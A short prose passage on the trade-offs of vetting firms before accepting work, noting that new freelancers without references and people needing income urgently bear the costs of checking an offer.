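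An applicant should use the quick check to decide whom to question further, and refuse a firm only when it can't or won't answer. For most firms, answering takes an email and a telephone call, but a freelancer with no past clients may lose her first contract because nobody can vouch for her. She could offer to meet the applicant at her bank or accountant's office, or pay in advance, but a new business may not be able to do either.

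Checking an offer can also mean losing it. A retired officer with a pension can let an offer lapse while he waits for a reply to his inquiries. Someone who has lost a government job and has rent to pay may not want to risk annoying the only firm that has answered.
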